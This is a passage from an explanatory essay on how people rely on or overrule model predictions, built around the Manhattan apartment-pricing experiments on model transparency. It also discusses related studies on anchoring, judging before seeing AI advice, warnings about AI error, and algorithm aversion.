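| Training apartments | 10, with the model | 3, without the model | 5, with the model |
| Times each test apartment appeared | Once | Twice | Once |
| Model's prediction shown before the final estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own guess at that prediction on screen | Yes | No | No |
| Own earlier price estimate on screen | No | Yes | No |
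| Clear groups closer to the model on apartment 12 | Yes | Not found | Yes, unless warned |

In Experiment 3, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's prediction for apartment 11 (p = 0.337) or apartment 12 (p = 0.847).

The result for apartment 11 adds little, because the earlier harm on that apartment was in prediction error, not deviation, and the researchers report no test of prediction error for Experiment 3.

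Apartment 12 is more informative. The clear groups deviated only about $3,000 less than the black-box groups, compared with $37,000 less in Experiment 1. The $3,000 estimate and its 95 percent confidence interval, from $29,000 less to $24,000 more, are calculated from the published variance tables. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of roughly $37,000, because people with two-feature and eight-feature models differed by about $43,000 (p = 0.001).

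Still, the $37,000 gap from Experiment 1 is uncertain. Comparing the two gaps directly gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is suggestive but not firm evidence that the new procedure shrank the gap.

If the gap did shrink, anchoring is one possible reason. Participants gave their first estimates before they knew there was a model, so the average estimate should have been about the same in every group. For apartment 12, these estimates were probably well below $1.5 million, since people without a model in Experiment 1 gave lower prices than everyone else. The clear groups would then have had the same helpful anchor on their screens as the black-box groups.

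Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest that seeing each layout earlier, without the weights, may have helped. Experiment 3 cannot separate this from anchoring, because every participant had taken that earlier look and could still see their own estimate. Hiding the first estimate during the second round would help separate the two. If the clear groups still did no worse, the earlier look would be the better explanation.

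Other changes could have mattered too. In Experiment 1, participants saw ten of the model's predictions next to actual sale prices before the test began. In Experiment 3, they had no such evidence that the model was accurate, so they may have been more willing to question it.

### The pilot

As a precaution, the researchers collected all twelve first estimates before introducing the model. In a smaller, earlier experiment, participants had estimated one apartment's price, seen the model and its prediction, and updated their estimate before moving on to the next apartment.

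People with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions than the other groups did (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001), although they had not yet seen those predictions. The researchers suspect that they had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them to new ones.

This made weight of advice harder to measure, because someone who starts near the model's prediction has little room to move toward it. It also shows that a clear model can influence an estimate even when none of its numbers are on the screen. Ordinary anchoring involves a particular number, such as $1.5 million, but here people seem to have learned a rule, perhaps that a bathroom is worth $350,000. That rule would give them a new inflated price for every apartment with too many bathrooms. The researchers point out that such a rule is often useful for ordinary apartments.

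### What Experiment 4 rules out

The harm also appeared in Experiment 4, where nobody guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

The guesses may not have contributed much. Without them, the gap between the clear and black-box groups on apartment 12 was nearly as large as the gap between the two-feature groups in Experiment 1. If low guesses had lowered the black-box group's estimates in Experiment 1, removing the guesses should have raised those estimates, but they fell by $40,000. This comparison is only a rough check because the two experiments also differed in training and in the order of the apartments.

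Dropping the guess removed only one anchor, although the researchers describe it as removing the potential for anchoring. Participants still saw the model's prediction of $1.5 million before giving their own price. Even those who had read the warning gave prices far above what the apartment was probably worth, plausibly because they anchored on that prediction.

Anchoring and overload could also combine. People start from the model's prediction, and an odd layout is a reason to move away from it. People who are busy studying the weights may miss that reason and stay where they started. Anchoring would then explain why everyone's price was too high, and overload would explain why the clear groups' prices were higher still.

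### Anchoring or a sensible use of advice?

Moving toward a model's prediction is not always a bias. Someone who knows little about Manhattan prices should give weight to a model that has been fairly accurate so far. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, define anchoring as giving the model more weight than its prediction deserves. They express this as a formula for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a student will pass a class:

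odds of a pass = (evidence from the student's record)^α × (evidence from the model's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each quantity in brackets is a ratio that is above 1 if it favors a pass and below 1 if it favors a fail. A perfectly rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, while an anchored person has β above 1.

Suppose the prior odds are even, the student's record favors a fail by 4 to 1, and the model predicts a pass. Given the model's reliability, its prediction should count as 3 to 1 evidence for a pass. The rational odds of a pass are then 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, so the student will probably fail. With β = 2, the person treats the prediction as 9 to 1 evidence, gets odds of 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, and agrees with the model.

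Overlooking part of the record can produce the same answer. With β back at 1 and α at 0.5, the record counts only as 1/2 and the odds are 1.5, again in favor of a pass. In the formula, overload lowers α and anchoring raises β. Both make people agree with the model more often, so we can't tell from their final answers alone which one is responsible, and this is also true of the apartment experiments.

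### More time to decide

If people stop adjusting too soon because adjusting takes effort, more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people on Mechanical Turk, who used ten facts about each student and a model's prediction to predict whether the student would pass a class. The researchers said the model was 85 percent accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, they reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where participants should have known enough to disagree.

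Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. They rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The trend was significant, but each person saw only two reversed cases at each time limit, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase was 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per additional second. Extra time could also have helped people read the student's record more fully, so the result is consistent with overload as well as anchoring.

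A second experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. This time the model lacked three useful facts that participants could see. One group worked alone, and four had the model, with different rules for how long each case lasted. Two of those four had 25 seconds per case when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of them also saw the confidence level.

When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds and the model's prediction were right only 37.5 percent of the time, about the same as the groups with a fixed or random time limit. When the screen also showed that the model's confidence was low, accuracy rose to 43.8 percent. Extra time thus did little when people had no reason to use it, and even when low confidence gave them one, they recovered only about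 a quarter of the accuracy they had lost by seeing the wrong prediction. Rastogi and colleagues did not test showing the confidence level without the extra time, so the extra time may not have contributed to the improvement.

Across all cases, the four groups with a model were 61 to 62 percent accurate, no better than people working alone. The group that got more time but no explanation also agreed with the model less often when its confidence was high. The researchers suspect that the long pauses on difficult cases made the model seem worse than it was.

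### Judging before seeing the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's prediction, or even the model. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tried this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, using an AI tool that gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those scoring 60 percent or more. Eleven saw the tool's results from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the results.

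The radiologists who saw the tool's results from the start agreed with it on 91 percent of findings, compared with 89 percent for those who judged first. Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, so the flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists who saw the results from the start marked 71 percent of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first.

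Comparing findings just above and just below the 60 percent cutoff helps show the effect of the flags, because those just above are only slightly more likely to be present but get a flag. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 48 percent of the findings just above the cutoff and 20 percent of those just below. For those who judged first, the figures were 40 and 25 percent.

The second group's 15-point difference can't have come mainly from the flags, because these radiologists answered before the flags appeared and rarely changed their minds afterward. The findings just above the cutoff were probably somewhat easier to see. The additional 13 points in the other group are a better estimate of the flags' influence.

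On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, those who saw the tool's results from the start were 96 percent accurate when the tool was right, compared with 94 percent for those who made a judgment before seeing them. When the tool was wrong, the first group was 62 percent accurate and the second 66 percent.

If the measured differences are real, judging first lowers accuracy by two percentage points when the tool is right and raises it by four when the tool is wrong, so it helps overall only if the tool is wrong more than a third of the time. This tool was right on 94 percent of all findings. Radiologists who saw its results from the start were 91 percent accurate overall, and those who judged first were 90 percent accurate. With so few radiologists, the differences could easily be chance. But the same arithmetic applies wherever a model is usually right, including on ordinary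 apartments.

The radiologists who judged first also seem to have become attached to their own answers. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5 percent of the ones that disagreed with the tool, although the tool was more accurate than they were. In Experiment 3, participants moved more than halfway toward the model's prediction on average. The radiologists were experts with a median of nine years' experience, while those participants had little reason to defend a guess about Manhattan apartment prices. Experts who judge first may anchor on their own answer instead of the model's.

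Recording a provisional diagnosis did not measurably slow the work. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though times varied so much between radiologists that a real difference could have gone undetected. But the radiologists who judged first found the tool less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Earlier studies with lay people had mixed results. As Fogliato and colleagues report, Green and Chen found that judging first made people slightly more accurate, while an earlier experiment from Fogliato's own group found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

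Asking for a judgment first is one example of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for measures that interrupt a quick decision and make people think it through. Other examples are checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such measures in an experiment with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by how much carbohydrate they saved and how similar they tasted.

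Some participants decided before seeing the model's suggestion and could then change their choice. A second group had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. But they still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

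People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. If they can choose whether to use a tool at work, they might avoid the version that best protects them from over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others.

Having people judge first may also be harder with a clear model than Experiment 3 suggests. In that experiment, participants gave all their first estimates before they knew about the model. A real-estate agent who prices one apartment after another is more like the people in the pilot. After a few cases, the agent's own estimate may already include the model's price for a bathroom. Collecting estimates for a whole batch of apartments before showing the model would help with the first batch, but less with later ones if the agent remembers the weights. Hiding the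 weights would make the model's pricing rule harder to learn, although an agent could still infer some of it from the predictions.

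## Whether visible weights make a model seem more authoritative

A third explanation for the clear groups' mistakes is that seeing the weights may have made the model seem more authoritative. Someone who sees a model add exactly $350,000 for each bathroom may assume it is based on careful market analysis and trust its price over their own doubts. Anchoring doesn't require this trust, since a price of $1.5 million can pull estimates upward even among people who think the model is poor.

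On this account, people with a clear model notice the three bathrooms and suspect the model's price is too high, but defer to it anyway. If overload is the cause, they don't notice the layout, so it never leads them to doubt the price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favored information overload as the explanation for why people who saw a model's weights and inputs were worse at correcting its errors. They did not test whether seeing the weights made the model seem more authoritative. A model can seem authoritative even to someone who doesn't understand it, because a person can be impressed by a formula without working through it.

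### How the instructions described the weights

The instructions for the clear two-feature group included the sentence "Each bathroom is worth $350,000." This describes the model, but it reads as a fact about apartments. The weight is an average from past sales, and apartments with more bathrooms tend to have more bedrooms. Among the 20 ordinary apartments that participants saw in training and testing, all five with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms. These apartments didn't show participants what a third bathroom would add to a one-bedroom apartment.

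The instructions also called the $260,000 that the model subtracts an "adjustment factor," without explaining what it adjusted for. Someone who believed all this had a reason to accept an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms. Only the clear groups read a description of the arithmetic, so any authority the model gained could have come from the instructions' wording as much as from the numbers on the screen.

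The weights may not have looked especially exact. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had rounded each estimated weight, staying within a quarter of its standard error, so participants saw $350,000 rather than, say, $347,260. If precision impresses people, these displays were only a mild test of that effect. They also omitted margins of error, which might have reminded people that the weights were estimates.

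### Confidence in the model

In Experiments 1 and 2, participants rated each prediction on a five-point scale, from confident that the model was wrong to confident that it was right. On ordinary apartments in Experiment 1, the clear two-feature group's ratings were 0.25 points higher on average than the black-box eight-feature group's (p < 0.001). This difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is small. In Experiment 2, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations and not significant (p = 0.303).

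The two results are less contradictory than they look. If ratings were about as spread out in Experiment 2 as in the other experiment, its d of 0.07 is a difference of about 0.08 points. Roughly pooling the two experiments gives a difference of just under 0.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But one group saw the weights of a two-feature model and the other saw an eight-feature model without weights, so either the visible weights or the number of features could have affected confidence. The clear two-feature group had also just guessed the model's prediction, usually more accurately than the other groups. A prediction that matches a person's own guess may seem right for that reason, whether or not the weights look authoritative. Participants in Experiment 4 rated their confidence without guessing first, so their ratings would be a cleaner test.

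Higher confidence didn't lead people to follow the model more closely, either, since the two groups' estimates were about equally far from its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who had not preregistered a hypothesis about confidence, point out this mismatch between what people said and did.

Ratings for apartment 12 would be more relevant, but they couldn't show by themselves whether visible weights make the model seem more authoritative. People who deferred to the model and people who overlooked the apartment's layout would both rate the model's $1.5 million price as probably right.

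### Weight of advice

The best evidence for the authority explanation is the weight of advice in Experiment 3. This measures how far people moved from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between the two. The averages for ordinary apartments were as follows.

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Clear model | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Black-box model | 0.55 | 0.60 |

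The researchers had planned to compare the clear two-feature group with the black-box eight-feature group, and that difference (0.64 against 0.60) was not significant (p = 0.205). But the variance tables in the preprint's appendix also compare both clear groups with both black-box groups, and this main effect of transparency was significant (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.0013).

The tests give different results for two reasons. The main effect uses all four groups, about 800 people instead of 400, so chance has less influence on it. It also measures a larger difference, because the planned comparison set the clear model with two features against the more persuasive of the two black boxes. That comparison was based on the prediction that a model with few features and visible weights would be the most persuasive of the four, and one with many features and hidden weights the least. The least persuasive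 was actually the black box with two features. Perhaps people gave a hidden model more credit when it used more information, although the effect of the number of features was not significant (p = 0.15).

The researchers did not preregister their test of the main effect, and searching through many tables will turn up some low p-values by chance. Still, a p-value of 0.0013 would remain significant after correcting for a dozen such tests. The effect is modest. For someone whose first estimate was $300,000 away from the model's prediction, the average difference of about 0.065 means moving roughly $20,000 closer to it.

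Weight of advice can also mislead because the formula ignores direction. It divides the size of a person's change by the size of the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Suppose someone estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and then lowers their estimate to $800,000. They have moved away from the model, but their weight of advice is 1, the same as if they had adopted its price. If they had raised their estimate to $1.2 million instead, it would be 3. A few such answers can raise a group's average considerably.

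Here, people with clear models also ended up closer to the model's predictions than people with black-box models did (p = 0.041), so their higher weight of advice probably reflects real movement toward the model.

### Why the pattern doesn't fit simple deference

If visible weights make a model seem more authoritative, people should follow a clear model more closely on both ordinary and odd apartments. This did not happen in any of the first three experiments. The table compares the results for people with clear models and people with black-box models.

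| | Ordinary apartments | Apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Farther from the model (p = 0.016) | Closer (p = 0.003) |
| Experiment 2 | No significant difference (p = 0.07) | Closer (p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 3 | Closer (p = 0.041) | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |

General deference can't explain why the effect in Experiment 1 reversed between the ordinary apartments and apartment 12.

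Experiment 3 is also a problem for the authority account. The same people who gave clear models more weight on ordinary apartments did not give them measurably more weight on apartment 12. If a typical first estimate for that apartment was $500,000 below the model's price, an additional 0.065 in weight of advice would have brought the clear groups about $33,000 closer to the model than the black-box groups. That is just outside the confidence interval for the actual difference, which extends to $29,000 closer. The calculation depends on the assumed first estimate, but it suggests that people who had already looked at the layout did not let the weights override what they had seen.

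A model's apparent authority might matter more when people know little about how well it performs. Participants in Experiment 3, unlike those in Experiment 1, never learned how accurate the model was, so an impressive display may have been their best evidence of its quality. This would explain why visible weights increased reliance on the model for ordinary apartments only in Experiment 3, but not the harm on apartment 12, which appeared in the experiments where people had seen the model's record.

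### Predictions labeled as a human expert's

The fifth group in Experiment 3 saw the same screens as the black-box eight-feature group, except that the label "Human Expert" replaced "Model." The researchers had expected the label to make a difference, but it did not significantly change deviation (p = 0.655) or weight of advice (p = 0.704).

Jennifer Logg had earlier found that people follow predictions labeled as an algorithm's more closely than those labeled as a person's when they know nothing about the predictions' quality. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their result differed because participants gained experience with the source over twelve apartments. This experience was limited, since participants could compare the predictions with their own estimates and the apartments' features but not with the apartments' sale prices.

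The result doesn't show that authority is irrelevant. Participants may have respected a model and a human expert about equally, and nobody saw predictions from a source with little standing, such as another participant. The expert also gave no reasons. With about 200 people per group, the comparison could have missed a difference of around 0.06 in weight of advice, which is nearly as large as the effect of visible weights. A better test would show everyone the same weights, described to some participants as an expert's pricing rule and to others as a beginner's first attempt.

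### The look of an explanation

Visible weights give people information, and they also look like an explanation. Researchers can separate the effects of the two with a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. For the apartment model, it might read, "The model calculated this price by applying its weights to the features of this apartment." If people follow a model more closely after reading that sentence, the information in the weights can't be the reason.

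Studies of other interface features suggest that appearances can affect how people respond to a system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to use a system when they can adjust it, even if their adjustments have no effect. They also cite a 2008 study by Alyssa Glass and colleagues, which found that explaining how complex software agents worked increased people's trust in them. Neither finding shows that these features make people trust a system more when it is wrong. If the system is good, being more willing to use it would be an improvement, and an explanation may increase trust because it is informative.

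Expertise may not protect people from trusting an explanation too much. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using two tools for interpreting models. One displays models designed to show each feature's effect, and the other, SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary of the study, the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. This fits the authority hypothesis, but people could also misuse a tool because they find its charts hard to read or misunderstand what it calculates.

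### Warnings about AI error

If people defer to a model because they overestimate it, warning them that it makes mistakes should make them defer less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants acted as clinicians and classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended on which color was more common. For 60 images, a label above the picture showed a simulated AI's recommendation, which was wrong on ten images with a particular 60-to-40 split of colors and right on the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more images without the recommendations.

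In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and the last group read neither. The second experiment, with 198 people, and the third, with 243, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

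The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment combine two subgroups of nearly equal size.

| | First 60 images | Last 25 images, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: warning | 17% | 14% |
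| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Partway through the task, people who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than people who had read nothing (p = 0.022), while people who had read "80% correct" did not (p = 0.262). But the two informed groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.997). Telling people how often the AI was wrong may have helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped more than telling them how often the AI was correct.

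The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment (p = 0.005). In the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice, but that experiment was too small to rule out a benefit like the one in the second. A rough calculation combining the published averages and standard deviations from both experiments suggests that the warning reduced errors made with the AI by about 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 16). Even with a warning, people in the third experiment made far more of these errors than people who never had the AI.

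The AI still had some influence on people after they stopped using it. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning later misclassified 24 percent of these images by themselves, significantly more than the 6 percent for people who had never used it. Those who had used it after reading the warning were in between and did not differ significantly from either group. Participants in the apartment researchers' pilot also seem to have applied a model's price for a bathroom to new cases.

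These experiments show that people can follow bad advice even when the display isn't crowded. The screen showed only one picture and a one-word recommendation, and people working alone rarely made a mistake on these images. Participants may have deferred to the AI, or some may have read the recommendation and barely looked at the picture. The AI gave no explanations, so the results can't show whether an explanation would have given it more authority.

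People also didn't have to overestimate the AI to follow it. People can know that a source makes mistakes and still fail to notice or correct a particular one. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong 17 percent of the time, and the two informed groups guessed 27 and 35 percent. The group with no information guessed 22 percent, also too high, yet it made the most errors on the images that the AI got wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80 percent of the people with AI advice said they had noticed mistakes in it.

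In each of the first two experiments, people who followed the wrong advice more often also reported more trust in medical AI (correlations of 0.37 and 0.35). But they reported their trust at the end of the experiment, so trust could be a result of following the advice as well as a cause.

Vicente and Matute report that earlier research on warnings was mixed. In a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues, participants followed incorrect advice even though the researchers had told them it was not always right. Kim and Song found that people accepted an AI's suggestions less often when they knew how well it performed, whether the message gave its accuracy or its error rate. Warnings can also do harm. Gaba and colleagues found that people trusted a fair model less after a warning about bias. In the tissue task, participants lost little by ignoring the AI because they could do the work themselves. But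 apartment buyers who ignored a model after a general warning would often be less accurate, because the model was better than they were on ordinary apartments.

### How to tell authority from overload

The warning in Experiment 4 was about the apartment, while Vicente and Matute's were about the AI. An experiment could test both kinds with the apartment model. One group would read that this apartment has one bedroom and three bathrooms, and another would read that the model sometimes makes large mistakes. Within each group, some people would see a clear model and others a black-box model. If overload causes the gap between clear and black-box models, the message about the apartment should eliminate it. If authority causes the gap, the message about the model should eliminate it, and the message about the apartment should leave most of it. The apartment message should only state the layout,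 without the request in Experiment 4's red text to take it into account.

A simpler method would be to have everyone type in the number of bedrooms and bathrooms before giving a price, so that nobody could overlook them. If people with the clear model still stayed closer to $1.5 million, overlooking the layout could not be the reason, and the model's apparent authority would become a more likely explanation. This would be more reliable than asking people afterwards what they remembered and analyzing only those who answered correctly. Fewer people who saw the clear model might remember the layout, and those who did might be unusually careful, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

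Neither design would show whether the model's authority comes from the weights themselves or from the impression that the model has been explained. To test this, researchers could add two displays to the usual clear and black-box versions. One would give the placebic sentence and no extra numbers. The other would show numbers that explain nothing, such as a listing code and the date of the last update, in the same place and at the same size as the weights. The table shows how estimates for apartment 12 should compare with those from a plain black-box display.

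| | If overload is the cause | If authority is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real weights | Closer to the model | Closer to the model |
| Placebic sentence, no extra numbers | Little change | Closer to the model |
| Irrelevant numbers, no explanation | Closer to the model | Little change |

The test would work only if participants read the irrelevant numbers. They might learn within a few apartments to ignore a listing code, whereas they have a reason to keep looking at weights. Researchers could check this with an eye tracker. If participants hardly looked at the irrelevant numbers, a null result would be weak evidence against overload.

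## Overruling a model after seeing how it works

People who stayed close to the model's price for apartment 12 relied on it too much. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is overruling a model that is closer to the truth than you are. Seeing how a model works can also lead to this mistake, because people may reject a good prediction when they dislike one of the model's weights.

In the apartment experiments, overruling the model was most evident in the clear eight-feature group. On ordinary apartments in Experiment 1, that group's estimates differed from the model's predictions by $164,000 on average, compared with $144,000 to $155,000 in the other three groups.

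### A weight that looks wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the model's negative weight on total rooms may have looked like a mistake. Readers can work out all eight weights from the predictions in the paper's appendix.

| Feature | Change in predicted price |
|---|---|
| Bathrooms | +$350,000 each |
| Floor area | +$1,000 per square foot |
| Bedrooms | +$90,000 each |
| Total rooms | −$25,000 each |
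| Days on the market | −$200 per day |
| Maintenance fee | −$110 per dollar of the fee |
| Distance from the subway | +$100,000 per mile |
| Distance from a school | +$100,000 per mile |

Each weight describes what happens when the other features stay the same. If the floor area and the number of bedrooms are fixed, an extra room means smaller rooms, so a deduction of $25,000 per room can make sense. It looks wrong because most people expect to pay more for an apartment with more rooms. An extra bedroom counts both as a bedroom and as a room, and the two weights together still add $65,000.

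The weights on distance look even stranger, because the model predicts a higher price for apartments farther from the subway. Perhaps apartments near Riverside Park are expensive and a longer walk from the trains, or perhaps the weight is mostly noise. It has little effect on the price, because every apartment in the researchers' data was within a quarter of a mile of the subway, so the weight never added more than about $23,000.

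Even someone with good reason to doubt the six additional weights could be wrong to reject the prediction. The weights barely improved the model's accuracy, and on the ordinary apartments, removing all six would not have changed the rounded price.

Removing only the negative weight on total rooms would have raised the ten predictions by between $62,500 and $125,000. Because the eight-feature model priced these ten apartments too low on average, this would have reduced its average error before rounding from about $183,000 to about $177,000. People who saw the eight weights had an average error of $248,000, which can't be explained just by their consistently correcting this one weight. It seems more likely that different people objected to different things, or that they lost confidence in the model and fell back on their own guesses.

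Experiment 3 also makes the negative weight a less convincing explanation. People who saw the same eight weights deviated from the model by only $125,000 on average, about the same as the clear two-feature group ($123,000) and less than the black-box groups ($131,000 with eight features and $142,000 with two). If seeing the negative weight on total rooms were enough to make people deviate more from the model, it should have done so here too.

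One difference is that participants in Experiments 1 and 2 had to guess each prediction before seeing it. This gave those who saw eight weights a reason to work through the formula, and they would probably have noticed the deduction for rooms. Someone who tries to follow a formula and gets a very different answer from the model, as many in this group did, may decide the model is unreliable. In Experiment 3, people could ignore the weights. Running the eight-feature version of Experiment 1 without the guesses would show whether guessing was responsible.

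### A model that looks too simple

People can also object to a model as a whole, for example because it seems too crude. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues tested this in *Keep It Mystic* with a laboratory forecasting task. All participants received advice from an algorithm that was simple but optimal, meaning no other method would have given better forecasts on average. Only one group learned the principles behind it.

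The explanation helped people understand the procedure better, but it also led them to value the advice less, use it less and make worse forecasts. Because the algorithm was optimal, they had little to gain from departing from it.

In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) ran laboratory experiments with algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much of the algorithm participants could see. The algorithms all gave identical advice, so its quality could not explain differences in how people used it.

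Participants' use of the algorithm's advice depended on whether they thought its complexity suited the task, not on how complex it really was. Those who found it too simple used its advice much less. The researchers describe a plateau, where use of the advice rises as an algorithm seems less simplistic, then levels off once it seems complex enough.

On this account, transparency is risky when a model is simpler than people expect. Someone who sees only good forecasts may imagine a sophisticated method, then be disappointed to learn that the model takes an average. If the method is as complex as they had imagined, an explanation shouldn't lower their opinion of it.

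People didn't consistently deviate more from the two-feature apartment model when they could see its weights, even though the model seems likely to cause this kind of disappointment. It prices a Manhattan home using only its floor area and number of bathrooms, and doesn't use six other facts shown on the same screen. In Experiment 1, people who saw the weights deviated from the model by $11,000 more on average than people with the black-box version. In Experiment 2, the two averages were the same after rounding, and in Experiment 3, people who saw the weights deviated by $19,000 less.

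But these comparisons don't test the same thing as the forecasting experiments. People with the black-box two-feature model knew that it used only two features, because they had to answer a question about the number of features before they could begin. They may have found the model too simple without seeing its weights, which might help explain why they relied on its advice the least of the four groups in Experiment 3. In a closer parallel, some participants would know nothing about the model, not even how many features it used.

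### Overruling at work

Laboratory participants have little experience with the task and little at stake. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with employees of a large multinational fashion company who used an algorithm to help decide product quantities. The experiment compared how employees used an interpretable model and an uninterpretable one.

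The employees were more likely to accept advice from the uninterpretable model than from the one they could understand, Sara Brown reports in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, though many companies would expect the opposite. The paper's title adds that an interpretable algorithm may lead to worse decisions. The employees were doing their own jobs, so the problem isn't limited to online workers pricing apartments in an unfamiliar city.

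This comparison isolates the effect of understanding a model less well than the apartment experiments did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the same predictions and changed only the display. The fashion company's employees worked with two different models, which can differ in their recommendations as well as in how easy they are to understand. If employees accepted one model more often, its recommendations may simply have looked more reasonable. A study could separate the two causes by showing the uninterpretable model's recommendations on both screens and adding an explanation to one, though the explanation might not accurately describe how the model works.

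Employees also overrule algorithms for reasons unrelated to seeing inside them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where staff could intervene in an algorithm's decisions. Blocking these interventions raised profits on average. The researchers had also ranked products by how well they expected each one to do after the proposed intervention. As predicted, interventions did harm at the bottom of the ranking, and the harm was smaller for products ranked higher. A second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries.

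The Zalando experiments compared allowing interventions with blocking them, so they show how much harm overruling the model did, but not whether explanations caused that harm. They do suggest that if a company can predict which interventions will do harm, it could block only those.

Overconfidence is one reason people overrule models they can't see into. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people used AI predictions to check facts. People responded too little to confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information rather than because they doubted the AI. An explanation that raises people's opinion of the model would do little to reduce this overconfidence. It might even increase it, if understanding a formula makes people feel more expert on the subject.

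Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. For the apartment model, though, this policy would need a measure of confidence that rated apartment 12 as uncertain. The model only multiplies and adds, so someone would have to build that measure.

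### Using the same weight for every case

Overruling a good prediction and accepting a bad one may look like separate problems, but one habit can produce both. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call it naive advice weighting. People average their own estimate with the algorithm's, and they give the algorithm the same weight every time:

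final estimate = w × model's prediction + (1 − w) × own estimate

With w = 1, a person copies the model, and with w = 0, they ignore it. The problem is that w stays the same whether or not the person has private information, meaning something relevant that isn't in the model's inputs, such as the moviegoer's broken leg.

Two apartments show why no single value works. The first, an ordinary two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment from the test set, sold for $1.7 million, exactly the model's displayed price. Suppose a participant estimates $1.3 million. The second is apartment 12, which the model prices at $1.5 million. Suppose it is really worth $650,000, about what apartment 11 sold for, and the participant estimates $700,000.

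| Weight on the model (w) | Ordinary apartment | Apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.70M (correct) | $1.50M ($850,000 too high) |
| 0.6 | $1.54M ($160,000 too low) | $1.18M ($530,000 too high) |
| 0 | $1.30M ($400,000 too low) | $0.70M ($50,000 too high) |

Participants in Experiment 3 gave the model a weight of roughly 0.6 on ordinary apartments. In this example, a person using that weight overrules the model on the first apartment, where it is right, and follows it much too far on the second, where it is wrong. Raising w would improve the person's estimate for the first apartment but worsen it for the second.

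Suppose someone prices ten apartments like the first for every one like apartment 12. If they give the model's estimate the same weight every time, the best weight is 1, and the average error is about $77,000, all of it from apartments like apartment 12. If they could use a weight of 1 for the ordinary apartments and 0 for the unusual ones, the average error would be less than $5,000. The example is idealized, because real models are rarely exactly right and people rarely know when to switch, but most of the possible gain comes from recognizing the unusual case.

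Averaging is often sensible, and a standard formula gives the best constant weight when the person's errors and the model's are unrelated:

w = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

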